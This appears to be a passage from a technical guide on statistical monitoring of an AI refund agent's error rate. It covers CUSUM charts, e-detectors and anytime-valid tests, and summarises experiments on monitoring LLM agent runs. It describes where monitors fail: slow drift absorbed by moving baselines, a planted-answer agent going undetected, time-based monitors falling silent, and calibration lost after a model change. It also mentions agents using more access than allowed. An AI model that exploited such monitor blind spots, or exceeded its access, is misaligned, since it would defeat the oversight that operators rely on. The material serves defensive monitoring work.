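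The CUSUM is also a chain of SPRTs. Each test starts at zero and has its lower line at zero, so it ends and a new one starts as soon as the evidence on balance favours the agent. When a test reaches the upper line, the chart raises an alarm. Because the chart runs so many tests, it needs a higher upper line than a single SPRT. If the shop reused the SPRT's +2.89 as the threshold, a sound agent would cause a false alarm about every 13 days.

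### Working out the false-alarm rate

The shop needs to know how often a given threshold will produce a false alarm. It could estimate this by simulating millions of refunds, or calculate it as Brook and Evans showed in 1972, by treating the chart as a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. This is true of the CUSUM if tasks fail independently, because the next value of S depends only on the current value and the next result.

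To limit the number of values the chart's score can take, the shop can divide the scores by 0.042, so that a success is worth −1 point and an error about 26.4, and then round 26.4 to 26. The rounding is harmless because it has the same effect as tuning the chart to a degraded rate of 6.1% instead of 6%.

As a small example, suppose the alarm threshold is 27 points. The first error puts the chart at 26 points, and 26 successes in a row bring it back to zero, so the alarm goes off only if a second error comes within the next 26 tasks. For a sound agent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or 41%. Let L be the average number of tasks before a false alarm, starting from zero. The agent takes 50 tasks on average to make the first error, then another 20.4 on average to either make the second error or return the chart to zero. In the 59% of cases where the chart returns to zero, the wait starts again,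 so L = 50 + 20.4 + 0.59 × L, which gives L = 172 tasks.

With a higher threshold there is one equation for every position. If L(i) is the average wait from i points, then

L(i) = 1 + p × L(i + 26) + (1 − p) × L(i − 1).

The wait is zero at any position at or above the threshold, and a chart at position zero stays there when the agent succeeds. A chart with a threshold of 136 points has 136 equations, which a computer solves immediately. In matrix form, the list of waits is (I − R)⁻¹ times a column of ones, where R contains the probabilities of moving between positions without an alarm. Putting the degraded error rate into the same equations gives the detection delay.

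Saccucci and colleagues work through a chart for detecting a rise in error rate from 1% to 2.5%. It has 320 positions and gives a false alarm every 29,249 items on average. Other researchers simulated the same chart and got close results, but they reported a single figure for three slightly different starting conditions, which the exact method distinguishes.

The calculation gives the figures below for the refund agent. The CUSUM thresholds give the same false-alarm rates as two of the daily rules. The CUSUM delays are for the worst case, in which the chart is at zero when the agent breaks.

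| Rule | Tasks between false alarms | Delay if the rate rises to 6% | Delay if the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five errors in a day | 2,000 | 140 | 550 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 79 points | 2,000 | 105 | 535 |
| Seven errors in a day | 25,000 | 250 | 3,200 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 136 points | 25,500 | 195 | 2,100 |

At the higher threshold, which is 5.7 on the original scale, the CUSUM catches a full degradation about 55 tasks sooner than the daily rule, but this prevents only about two wrong refunds. It catches a rise to 3% eleven days sooner and prevents about eleven wrong refunds. At the lower threshold, the CUSUM hardly helps with this smaller rise. Counting errors each day is a reasonable choice for a shop that expects large faults and wants to avoid logarithms.

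The shop can change p1, the degraded rate used for the scores. Setting it close to p0 makes the chart catch small rises sooner and large ones later. Mousavi and Reynolds compared two charts for a process with a 1% baseline, both with a false alarm about every 17,000 items. The chart tuned to 2.5% took 848 items to detect a rise to 2%, while the one tuned to 4% took 1,102. For a rise to 10%, the first took 58 items and the second took 51. A Shewhart chart with the same rate of false alarms took 1,679 items to detect the rise to 2% and 96 to detect the rise to 10%. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* lists settings for 18 baseline rates between 0.1% and 4%, so operators can look them up instead of calculating them.

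### Starting the chart partway up

The CUSUM takes longest to raise an alarm when it starts from zero, which is a drawback just after a repair, when the agent may still be broken. The usual remedy is a head start, which means starting the chart above zero, often at half the threshold. If the refund agent's chart starts at 68 points instead of zero, the average time to catch an agent that is still degraded falls from 195 tasks to 122, while the average time to the first false alarm for a sound agent falls by only 3%. Saccucci and colleagues report that the chemical company DuPont used head starts in more than 100,000 CUSUM charts a day, nearly always at half the threshold.

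A head start helps only until the chart first drops to zero, so a comparison that covers only the start makes a chart that has one look better than it is. This happened with the geometric CUSUM, which counts the successes between errors and so needs updating only when an error occurs. Two researchers concluded that it was more sensitive than the task-by-task version, even though they had proved that the two raise alarms at the same moments if they start from equivalent positions. Saccucci and colleagues traced the mistake to a hidden head start in the geometric chart and to faulty simulations. The shop can use whichever version is more convenient.

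### When errors come in clusters

All of these calculations assume that task results are independent of one another. Agents' errors often cluster, for example when a batch of customers asks about the same confusing offer. Mousavi and Reynolds measured how mild clustering affects charts designed for independent results. They kept the overall error rate at 1% but raised the chance of an error straight after another error to 10.9%, a correlation of 0.10 between neighbouring results. The average time between false alarms fell by more than half, from 29,135 items to 11,200 for the Shewhart chart and from 29,249 to 12,661 for the CUSUM.

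Raising the threshold would restore the old rate of false alarms but make the chart slower to detect a rise in errors. Mousavi and Reynolds instead changed the scores so that each one depends on both the current result and the previous one. With the same correlation of 0.10, an error by the refund agent after a success would still score +1.10, but an error after another error would score only +0.27. Even a sound agent often makes a second error after the first, so the second is little evidence that the error rate has risen.

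Mousavi and Reynolds tested the new scores with a stronger correlation of 0.20, after adjusting every chart to give a false alarm about every 17,000 items. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the ordinary CUSUM needed 1,115 items, the adjusted one 897 and the Shewhart chart 2,476. The adjustment requires an estimate of the correlation from a long period of sound work, which they assume the operator has. A shop with 500 trial refunds and ten errors doesn't have enough data, since it may never have seen two errors in a row. It can still partly protect itself by setting the threshold higher than the independent calculation suggests and checking how many alarms turn out to be false over the following months.

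## What the theorems say about delay and false alarms

The CUSUM detected the refund agent's faults sooner than a daily count with the same rate of false alarms. That comparison covered only a few rules, but a 1986 proof shows that no better rule exists for the simplest version of the problem. The theory behind the proof also gives the length of the delay, which depends on how rare false alarms must be and how far apart the two error rates are.

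### The shortest worst-case delay

A rule's delay depends on when the fault starts. If the chart is just below its threshold at that moment, the next error raises the alarm, but if the chart is at zero, the same fault takes much longer to detect. No rule with a given ARL0 has the shortest average delay for every possible starting moment, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) point out in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work.

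In 1971 Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst-case average delay, which is the average delay after the change for whichever change time and earlier record make it longest. By this criterion, the best rule is the one with the shortest worst-case delay among those whose ARL0 is at least a chosen figure.

The CUSUM's delay is longest after any record that leaves the chart at zero, so the CUSUM delays in the previous section were already worst cases. Lorden proved that the CUSUM comes close to the best possible rule when ARL0 is very large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is the best at any ARL0, meaning that no other rule using the same successes and errors can have the same ARL0 and a shorter worst-case delay.

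Moustakides's proof assumes that results are independent and that the error rate jumps once, from a known p0 to a known p1. It covers only the worst-case delay. The gain from a head start doesn't contradict it, because a fault that begins after the chart has dropped to zero takes as long to catch as it would without the head start.

Both Xie and colleagues and *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) call Lorden's measure pessimistic. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic one, which still assumes the fault starts at the worst moment but averages over the earlier record. The choice hardly matters for the refund agent. A sound agent's chart is at zero about 47% of the time and seldom far above it, so a fault that starts at a typical moment is detected only about a dozen tasks sooner than in the worst case.

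The worst case can also occur in practice. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives Lorden's measure by letting the moment of change depend in any way on the earlier record. A shop creates such a dependence if it gives the agent harder refunds after a clean month, because the error rate then rises just when the chart is at zero.

### Why the delay grows with the logarithm

A degraded refund agent adds an average of 0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.0417, or about 0.0267, to the total with each task. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two error rates, written K1 here. It measures how much evidence of a fault one task provides on average when the agent really is faulty. In general,

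K1 = p1 × ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The corresponding figure for a sound agent, K0, is 0.0189, which is how much each of its tasks lowers the total on average.

Lorden treated the chart as a series of tests, with a new one starting at every task. Each test raises an alarm when its likelihood ratio reaches some large number, say 10,000. By the reasoning that set the SPRT's upper line, a given test has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising an alarm on a sound agent. Lorden proved that the average time to the first false alarm from any of the tests is then at least 10,000 tasks.

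On the logarithmic scale the threshold is ln 10,000, or 9.21. A degraded agent gains 0.0267 per task, so it needs about 9.21/0.0267 = 344 tasks to reach the threshold. The general formula for the delay is ln(ARL0)/K1, and Lorden also proved that no rule can do substantially better when ARL0 is very large. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the threshold and about 86 tasks to the delay, whether ARL0 was 1,000 or 100,000 before the change.

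For the values of ARL0 that a shop would choose, the estimate of 344 tasks is too high, and the real delay is about 160. Tests that start on neighbouring tasks rise and fall together, so they produce far fewer separate false alarms than the same number of independent tests would. A threshold of 9.21 gives a false alarm less than once in half a million tasks. It is safe for someone who can't calculate the exact threshold, but it doubles the delay.

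### Delays for particular error rates

Two standard formulas come much closer:

- ARL0 = (e^h − h − 1)/K0
- delay = (h + e^−h − 1)/K1

These formulas are approximations, because they treat the total as moving smoothly and leave out how far an error can carry it past the threshold h. For a chosen ARL0, solving the first formula gives h, and putting h into the second gives the delay. With an ARL0 of 10,000, the refund agent has an h of 5.27 and a delay of 160 tasks.

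The exact calculation in the previous section gave delays of 105 and 195 tasks for its two CUSUM charts. The formulas give 104 and 194 for the same ARL0s, but they put the second chart's threshold at about 6.2 instead of 5.7. So the shop should use the formulas to estimate delays and the exact method to set the threshold.

The table assumes that the operator has tuned each chart to the rise that actually happens.

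| Rise in error rate | Delay if ARL0 is 1,000 | Delay if ARL0 is 10,000 | Delay if ARL0 is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | 14 | 21 | 29 |
| 2% to 6% | 81 | 160 | 245 |
| 2% to 3% | 320 | 995 | 1,940 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 330 | 1,240 | 2,750 |

The shop detects a large fault within a day even if it allows only one false alarm in three years. When ARL0 is 10,000, a rise from 2% to 3% takes about six times as long to detect as a rise from 2% to 6%, because each task provides only a twelfth as much evidence.

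When errors are rare, even a tripling of the error rate takes a long time to detect. For low rates, K1 is roughly p0 × (r × ln r − r + 1), where r is the new rate divided by the baseline. If the baseline falls from 2% to 0.1% and r stays at 3, each task provides about a twentieth as much evidence. An agent whose error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% then works for 12 days before the alarm.

Even that delay comes with more false alarms per error. With an ARL0 of 10,000, a sound agent with a 0.1% error rate makes only ten errors between false alarms, whereas the refund agent makes 200. To allow 200 errors between false alarms, the chart for rare errors would need an ARL0 of 200,000, and the delay would grow to about 3,260 tasks, more than a month. Since no rule with the same ARL0 can detect the rise sooner from the same record, the shop needs more data. It could pool the records of several agents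 that share a model, or count a more common event that rises along with the rare one, such as payments that the bank's own checks reject.

All these delays apply to faults that last until someone notices them. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the usual criteria may not suit changes that end on their own. If a supplier's faulty update degrades the refund agent for one day, the fault lasts 100 tasks, which is shorter than the average delay of the chart with an ARL0 of 10,000. The useful measure for such a fault is the chance of an alarm while it lasts.

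### Tuning for the wrong rise

The shop rarely knows how bad the next fault will be. Like the combined likelihood ratio, a chart tuned to 6% tends to rise only if the true error rate is above about 3.65%. At a steady 3%, it raises an alarm only when an unlucky run of errors takes it to the threshold, much as in a false alarm.

*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects the delay as ARL0 grows. If the new rate makes the chart rise on average, the delay grows with the logarithm of ARL0. If the chart neither rises nor falls on average, the delay grows with the square of the logarithm. If the chart still falls on average, the delay grows as a power of ARL0. For the refund agent at 3%, the exponent is about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in ARL0 eventually multiplies the delay by about 2.2 instead of adding a fixed number of tasks.

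The next table compares charts tuned to 6% and to 3%, using the same kind of approximation.

| ARL0 | Tuned to 6%, rises to 6% | Tuned to 6%, rises to 3% | Tuned to 3%, rises to 6% | Tuned to 3%, rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 160 | 1,320 | 200 | 995 |
| 100,000 | 245 | 3,910 | 350 | 1,940 |
| 1,000,000 | 330 | 10,100 | 500 | 2,970 |

With an ARL0 of 100,000, the chart tuned to 6% takes 39 days to detect a steady 3% error rate, and the chart tuned to 3% takes 19. The setting in the last row would be excessive for the shop, but it would still give a company whose agents handle 100,000 tasks a day a false alarm every ten days.

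Tuning too low adds less delay than tuning too high. The chart tuned to 3% catches a full degradation only 40 tasks later in the first row and 105 tasks later in the second. When the operator knows only a range for the degraded rate, Zhou and colleagues recommend tuning to its lower end. The shop should therefore set p1 at the smallest rise it would want to act on, even if it expects larger ones.

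Any running score that adds points for failures, subtracts points for successes and stops at zero is a CUSUM for some rise in the error rate, whether or not its designer chose one. Suppose the shop decides by feel that ten good refunds make up for one bad one. For an agent with a 2% baseline, this chart is tuned to detect a rise to 23%, and the score tends to rise only if the error rate is above 9%. A tripling of the error rate to 6% would look like ordinary bad luck for a long time.

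Zhou and colleagues found such scores in systems that let agents reuse stored solutions. These systems count a solution's successes and failures equally, and some place no limit on the credit it can build up. With no limit, a solution whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25% has at least a 50% chance of never being retired under one system's rule and 89% under another's.

They then replayed 156 cases in which a stored solution had gone out of date, using records of language models answering questions. At the end, the two counting rules still had about half of the outdated solutions in use, compared with 2% for a CUSUM with properly weighted scores. Most of these solutions had become wrong 75% to 90% of the time, so the counting rules failed mainly because of the credit built up earlier. In 217 cases where the solutions had become only partly wrong, a counter with equal weights and a floor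 at zero needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best weighting. The power-law delay is real, but these cases were too mild a test for it to matter much.

A wrong baseline does more harm than a wrong degraded rate. The shop's trial was too small to rule out a true baseline of 3.6%. If that is the true baseline, a chart designed for a 2% baseline and an ARL0 of 10,000 will produce a false alarm about every 640 tasks, or about once a week instead of once every 100 days.

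*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) handles this uncertainty by designing the CUSUM for the two possibilities that are hardest to tell apart, which for the refund agent are a baseline of 3.6% and a degraded rate of 6%. This chart keeps its ARL0 for any baseline up to 3.6%, but it takes about 460 tasks instead of 160 to detect a rise to 6%. Checking a few thousand more refunds before granting autonomy would remove most of the extra delay.

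### Betting against a sound agent

The exact threshold for a CUSUM depends on independent results and a fixed baseline rate. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops monitors whose ARL0 guarantee holds under weaker conditions and whose threshold requires no calculation. These monitors can be explained through a betting game.

Suppose a gambler adds one euro to a pot before every refund and bets the whole pot that the agent has degraded. Each outcome multiplies the pot by its likelihood ratio, so an error triples it and a success shrinks it by about 4%. At the baseline rate the bet is fair, because 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1. After any number of tasks, the pot therefore contains, on average, as many euros as the gambler has put in.

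The shop raises an alarm when the pot reaches €10,000. For a sound agent, the pot's average size at the alarm equals the average number of tasks completed by then, so a false alarm takes at least 10,000 tasks on average.

An e-detector is a running score whose average when the monitor stops, if the agent is sound, is never more than the average number of tasks watched. This holds for any stopping rule. The pot above is the Shiryaev–Roberts chart, an older method that adds up the evidence for every possible starting moment of the fault. The CUSUM, written with ratios instead of logarithms, keeps only the largest of these amounts. It is also an e-detector, but it never exceeds the pot, so Shin and colleagues recommend the pot when the operator can't calculate a tighter threshold for the CUSUM.

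The guarantee requires only that, while the agent is sound, the chance of an error on the next task never exceeds p0, whatever has happened before. The rate can vary below that limit, for example between weekdays and weekends. But if errors cluster and p0 is set at the average rate, the condition fails. Another error is more likely than average straight after the first, so a bet at odds based on the average would favour the gambler. Xie likewise argues that monitors for language models may need to look for changes in how results depend on earlier ones. The shop would have to set p0 at the highest chance of error it considers acceptable after any sequence of earlier results, not at the average.

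The simple threshold makes detection somewhat slower. By an approximate calculation, the pot with a €10,000 limit gives the refund agent a false alarm every 14,000 tasks and detects a rise to 6% in about 200 tasks. A CUSUM with a threshold calculated for an ARL0 of 10,000 takes 160 tasks to detect the same rise.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose scoring varies too much from season to season for a simple model. With the ARL0 set at 1,000 games, the monitor signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. This shows that the method can be used on messy data, but a single case with a well-known change doesn't show how quickly the method usually detects one.

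### Covering many degraded rates at once

An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. A monitor can therefore average e-detectors tuned to different degraded rates, instead of choosing a single p1, and keep the ARL0 guarantee.

Suppose the gambler puts half of each euro on 3% and half on 6%, and the shop raises the alarm at €100,000. If the rate rises to 6%, the half staked on 6% has to grow twice as much as a whole euro would. That takes ln 2/0.0267, or about 26 extra tasks, which brings the delay to about 310 tasks at most, compared with 245 for the CUSUM tuned to 6% with the same nominal ARL0. If the rate rises to 3%, the delay is about 2,500 tasks at most, compared with 3,910 for the same CUSUM. Splitting the stake is hardly worthwhile when ARL0 is only 10,000, because the CUSUM tuned to 6% then catches a rise to 3% in 1,320 tasks.

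Covering a range of rates lengthens the guaranteed delay, but not in proportion to the range's width. For the refund agent and an ARL0 of 10,000, Shin and colleagues' formulas guarantee a worst-case delay of at most about 450 tasks for a rise to 6% if the operator knows the degraded rate. If the operator knows only that it lies between 3% and 20%, the limit is about 640 tasks. Real delays are much shorter than these limits, as the figure of 200 tasks above shows, but the comparison gives a sense of how much not knowing p1 adds to the delay.

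An older approach tries every possible degraded rate with every starting moment and keeps the largest result. Lorden proved in 1971 that such a chart does nearly as well as one tuned to the true rate when ARL0 is very large. But it needs more memory and computation as the record grows, and Shin and colleagues note that taking the largest bet over all rates does not in general give a valid e-detector. Averaging the bets instead keeps the ARL0 guarantee.

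All these methods still need a value for p0, or at least an upper limit. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* treats the rates before and after the change as unknown. That removes the need for an accurate trial, but the monitor can then detect only changes in the agent's error rate. It has no change to detect if the agent was already making errors 6% of the time when the shop granted it autonomy and never got worse.

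### A limit on the chance of any false alarm

ARL0 is the average number of tasks before a false alarm, so a chart with a finite ARL0 will eventually raise one even if the agent stays sound. If the shop uses the refund agent for 10,000 tasks, about 100 days, and monitors it with a chart whose ARL0 is also 10,000, a sound agent has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in that time.

A manager concerned about wrongly demoting the agent before the period ends would do better to limit the chance of that directly, for example by raising the ARL0 of the ordinary CUSUM. Keeping the chance of a false alarm in 10,000 tasks to 5% requires an ARL0 of about 195,000. The delay in detecting a rise in the error rate to 6% is then about 270 tasks instead of 160.

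The betting game gives the same kind of limit without a calculated threshold. The gambler now starts with one euro and adds no more. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one euro into 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The gambler splits the euro into 10,000 equal stakes and starts a new bet with one stake before each refund. If the shop raises an alarm when the total reaches €20, a sound agent has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm during the whole period. A rise in the error rate to 6% takes about 310 tasks to detect.

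This guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds however often the shop looks at the total, and even if the shop ends the period early. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value after each new result is certain to reject a sound system eventually. The once-a-day entrance exam in the first section fails in the same way, but more slowly.

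If the deployment has no fixed end, the gambler can start each new bet with a smaller stake, so that all the stakes add up to no more than one euro. But if a fault begins late, only tiny stakes are left to bet on it. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) proved in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that if a method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow with at least the logarithm of the time before the fault. For the refund agent, that means roughly 86 more tasks of delay each time the sound period becomes ten times longer. A CUSUM's worst-case delay stays the same however late the fault begins.

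Earlier methods could be much slower still. Liu and colleagues measured one whose median delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. It lost small bets while nothing was wrong and had to recover those losses after the change, much like a running total without the CUSUM's reset. Their own method, which continually starts new bets, detected changes two to five times sooner after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. These tests used simulated data and images to look for changes in a model's inputs, and did not use records of errors.

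Limiting the probability of any false alarm suits a fixed period, especially if a wrong demotion is hard to reverse, for example because it ends a contract. ARL0 suits a company that plans to use the agent for years and restart the monitor after each alarm, because it translates directly into the number of needless demotions per year. A 5% limit covers only one agent over one period, so a company monitoring 100 sound agents this way could still have up to five needless demotions per period on average. Cutting the limit to 1% would reduce that to at most one, but would add about 60 tasks to the delay for every agent that really degrades.

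## Experiments on agent runs

The delays and thresholds in the previous section assume independent results and a known baseline. Several researchers have tried the same methods on AI agents, whose records fit those assumptions less well. Most of them used a within-run monitor, which checks the steps of a single task as they happen, so that a refund, for example, can be stopped before it goes wrong. The shop's chart is an across-run monitor, which uses one result per finished refund. A within-run alarm gives little information about the next refund, so on its own it justifies stopping the task but not demoting the agent.

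### Adding up surprise within a run

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a within-run CUSUM on 2,823 runs. The agents used three software frameworks and four models: two sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The paper puts the number of runs with real tools at 770 in one place and at all 2,823 in another.)

The monitor learns only from healthy runs. It turns each step into a list of numbers that describe the text, the model's confidence in its words, and the tool call. A small network predicts the numbers for the next step, and the gap between prediction and result is that step's surprise. The CUSUM adds up the surprises, subtracting a fixed allowance at each step so that the total falls back towards zero while the surprises are ordinary. Dubey set the threshold so that only 5% of a separate set of healthy runs crossed it at any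 point.

This budget applies to each run, so it allows far more false alarms than the charts in earlier sections. With 98 good refunds a day, the monitor would raise about five false alarms a day on the refund agent. If it caught 60% of the two bad refunds, about four in five alarms would be false.

Dubey deliberately caused most of the failures by interfering with a run at a known step. The table shows how many of the failures the monitor detected in nine sets of runs.

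| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of the nine sets |
| The agent abandons its goal | 66% to 86% in four of the five sets that include it |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is good at catching failures that change how the agent acts, but poor at catching those that change only the information it works from (content failures). The same pattern appeared in ATBench, other researchers' set of agent runs with safety labels. There the monitor flagged 51% of the runs in which the agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. Adding measurements that compare each tool's result with the request raised detection of content failures from 27%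 to 58%. A wrong but plausible number still looks normal to such a monitor, so for the refund agent it would probably catch an endless order lookup but miss a payment of €54 that should have been €45.

A simple program can catch that payment by recalculating it. Dubey wrote one that recomputed each run's stated total from the tool results, and it caught 60% of failures without flagging any of 63 successful runs. The CUSUM monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63 successful runs. With a second check that the agent had made every required tool call, the program caught 96%. Dubey had designed these checks after looking at failures from the same runs, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93% with no false alarms. When a check failed, sending the agent back to an earlier step and telling it which check had failed fixed 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% for simply trying again.

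### Short runs leave little to add up

A CUSUM needs several observations after a fault before its total reaches the threshold. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler one that judges each step separately by its distance from healthy steps. Across 1,002 runs with injected failures, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the failure, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

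The number of steps remaining after a failure also explains most of the difference in detection rates between models. The monitor detected 38% of failures in the Gemini runs and 57% in comparable Qwen runs, but the Gemini runs had a median of four steps after the failure, against eight for Qwen. Among runs with similar numbers of remaining steps, the rates were 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.

In AFTraj-2K, another outside collection of agent runs, 61% of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps of the failure. The monitor's AUROC there was 0.745. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor ranked the runs usefully, but with its threshold set for a false-alarm limit of 5%, it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random flagging would.

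A five-step refund is too short for this method to help much. For short tasks, the CUSUM is more useful across runs, where a fault affects hundreds of refunds and the evidence can build up.

### When the model changes

Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan for injecting failures. The AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and 75% of healthy runs caused an alarm. Recalibrating on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the failures were detectable and the old calibration had caused the poor result. Moving the monitor to the smaller Qwen model also reduced its AUROC to chance, but recalibration raised it only to 0.556, so that test is weaker evidence that the calibration was at fault.

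If a supplier replaced the refund agent's model overnight, a monitor with this problem would stop about 74 of the next day's 98 good refunds. The alarms would show only that the new model behaves differently, but staff might take them as proof that it is worse.

Fitting Dubey's monitor takes 1.7 seconds, but collecting the runs takes longer. Dubey treats 15 healthy runs as the minimum. If the threshold were simply the highest score among 15 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The shop also has to know that the new runs are healthy. Dubey knew which runs contained an injected failure, but a shop with a new model doesn't know which of its runs are faulty. If the new model is worse and nobody checks the runs, the recalibrated monitor will treat the worse behaviour as normal.

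A CUSUM on finished refunds avoids this problem because its baseline, p0, is the error rate the shop accepted when it granted autonomy. If a new model makes errors 6% of the time, the chart should raise an alarm, and nobody should adjust p0 to prevent it. Some parts of the chart, such as an estimate of how strongly errors cluster, may still need updating. Xie recommends treating calibration and monitoring as one system, so that an alarm can also suspend guarantees based on the old data.

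### A test built on a verifier's scores

Many developers use a verifier, a second model that scores an agent's work after each step. An operator can stop a run when its score is low, but the false-alarm rate is unknown. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores into a sequential test. The test resembles the SPRT, but it distinguishes successful runs from unsuccessful ones instead of distinguishing between two error rates, and it stops only to reject a run.

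The method starts with a set of finished runs that people or programs have marked as successes or failures. Half of these runs serve to estimate the likelihood ratio. For each step, a simple statistical model estimates the probability p of success from all the scores so far, and the ratio is

((1 − p)/p) × (share of successes/share of failures).

The second factor corrects for how common failures were in the calibration data. The method estimates the ratio for the whole sequence at once. Multiplying ratios step by step, as in the refund chart, would be wrong here because a verifier's successive scores on one run depend heavily on one another.

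The method uses the other half of the runs to set the threshold. It records the highest ratio in each successful run, then picks a threshold that few of these maxima exceed, with a margin for the limited number of runs. The threshold has to come from data because the ratios are estimated. If they were exact, the betting argument would allow a fixed threshold of 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, with two tool-using agents and with Claude Sonnet 4 working step by step. They calibrated on 20% of the runs and repeated each test with 50 random splits. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

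| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold close to the fixed one | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold from data | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score with a threshold from data | 12% | 36% |

The data-based threshold keeps false alarms within the limit, and using this kind of threshold on the ratio instead of the raw score more than doubles the number of failures caught. On a set of mathematics problems with a 30% limit on false alarms, the test took 5.5 steps on average to stop a failing run, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. Stopping runs early also reduced the agent's accuracy on that set from 57% to 49% and cut its token use by 16%.

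The guarantee covers only false alarms. The number of failures the test catches depends on the verifier, and the verifiers in these experiments were modest, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. A shop would want a false alarm limit well below 40%. At a 5% limit, with the split of the error budget that Sadhuka and colleagues use, the threshold alone requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

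A few hundred calibration runs were enough in the experiments, where the agents failed often. The refund agent fails only 2% of the time, so collecting 100 failures would take about 5,000 refunds. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, so it no longer holds after a change of model until someone calibrates again.

### Seconds or steps

A monitor that measures time in seconds can lose its calibration even when the agent stays the same. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied a within-run monitor whose score rises when a coding agent's actions go badly and falls back towards a baseline with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of 25 to 59 actions each, changing only the time between actions.

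| Seconds between actions | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 150 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the threshold, out of 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Median number of alarms per run | 18 | 18 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same behaviour thus sets off an almost constant alarm in a fast agent and almost none in a slow one. Modgil found the same pattern with a much simpler score that adds 0.15 for each failed action and has the same half-life. With 60 seconds between actions, the score loses 24% of its value before the next action, so it levels off at about 0.62 even if every action fails. With 1.5 seconds between actions, five failures in a row trigger an alarm. A CUSUM that updates once per action raised alarms at the same actions at every speed.

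In five test runs with a small model, the median gap between actions was 1.5 seconds, which is in the constant-alarm range. In the first version, Modgil claimed that this was true of autonomous coding in general. A correction limits the claim to the agent he measured, because production agents with stronger models act more slowly and have shorter sessions, in which the score never reached its maximum.

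Demotion slows an agent down. If each refund waits several minutes for approval, a clock-based monitor will probably stop raising alarms whether or not anyone has fixed the agent, and a manager could mistake this for recovery. The monitor's behavior here is inferred from the arithmetic of the half-life, because Modgil didn't measure agents that wait for approval. Across runs, a rule such as "five errors in an hour" has the same weakness, because its false-alarm rate changes with the number of customers. Measuring in tasks instead of time avoids the problem.

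### Baselines that move

Some agents are supposed to change as they learn, which makes a fixed baseline hard to use. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five GPT-4o-mini agents that answered 50 questions and passed answers to one another. The right answers to ten of the questions changed over time. In each round, the researchers summarized all the agents' answers as a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. The chart therefore tracked changes in the group's answers across rounds, not how often they were wrong.

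With fixed limits calculated from rounds 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned new answers. Most of these alarms disappeared when the limits were recalculated from the latest 200 rounds. The researchers then made one agent start giving a planted answer in up to 75% of its replies. When the agent switched over 10 rounds, the chart with moving limits detected the change. When the switch took 800 rounds, the limits moved with the answers and the chart raised few alarms, although the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower.

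Helm and colleagues also prove that a chart with a moving baseline can detect a lasting shift only until the shift fills the window. After that, the baseline contains only the new behaviour, and the chance of an alarm falls back to the false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same limitation. It keeps the sum it built up while the window was filling, but a slow enough change adds almost nothing to that sum.

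Suppose the shop recalculated p0 every day from the last 20 days of refunds. If the error rate crept from 2% to 6% over 400 days, it would never be more than about a tenth of a percentage point above the recalculated baseline. A chart with p0 fixed at 2% would raise an alarm long before the rate reached 6%.

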